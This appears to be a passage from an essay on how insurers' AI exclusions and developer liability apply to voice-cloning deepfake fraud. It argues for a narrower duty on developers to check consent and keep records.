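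State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. That figure doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion. In July 2026 the commentator McMullin told Insurance Journal (2026) that "we don't know yet what each insurer is going to do", though he expected rapid adoption. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) still described the exclusions as spreading.

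None of this removes the manufacturer's crime cover, even if its own general liability policy includes CG 40 47, because an exclusion in a liability policy cannot change what a crime insurer owes under a separate contract. Headlines about insurers "excluding AI" are mostly about liability insurance, and Salangsang notes that leading cyber insurers have instead moved toward covering AI risks.

A crime policy could still have its own AI exclusion. Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* lists crime among the types of insurance that are beginning to include sweeping AI exclusions. In a crime policy, Berkley's phrase "by any person or entity" could defeat a deepfake claim, because the criminal is a person who used AI.

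The exclusions can hurt a victim indirectly. A young AI voice company without coverage may be unable to pay a $2 million judgment, which makes both the victim's lawsuit and the insurer's right of subrogation worth less.

### Would liability make the tools safer?

The argument for making developers pay is that they can prevent misuse more cheaply than its victims can. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes Coalition's Daniel Woods as saying that attackers need only about ten seconds of footage of a corporate leader, and that most businesses can't avoid providing it. A developer can check that the person being cloned has agreed, keep records of who made each clone, and add a hidden watermark to the audio. According to the Speechify complaint, the cheapest plan that includes cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually. A single $2 million judgment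 would equal the revenue from nearly 8,800 annual subscriptions at that price, so even a small risk of liability would justify spending on better checks. An insurer covering that liability would also have reason to require them.

However, criminals can use openly available models. Anyone can download capable voice-cloning software and run it on a home computer, where no company sees the script or the user's name. Resemble AI's free Chatterbox model adds a watermark to the audio it produces, but a user can remove that step from the code. A group like the one in the New York indictment could easily afford to hire someone to set this up.

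This is a good reason to expect less from liability, but liability could still do some good. Some offenders use a paid service because it is easy, and better checks would stop some of them or leave a record for the police. The objection is stronger against a broad rule that made developers pay for every fraud. Victims can trace a clone mainly when the developer keeps records or offers a way to recognize its audio, so such a rule would fall hardest on the companies that help with tracing and might encourage them to stop.

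I think a narrower duty would be better, under which a developer would have to confirm consent before cloning a voice, keep account records for a reasonable time, and act on reports of abuse. A developer that did these things would not owe the manufacturer $2 million if a criminal still used its service for the fraud. The number of frauds this would prevent depends on how many criminals use commercial services instead of free models, and there is no public count.
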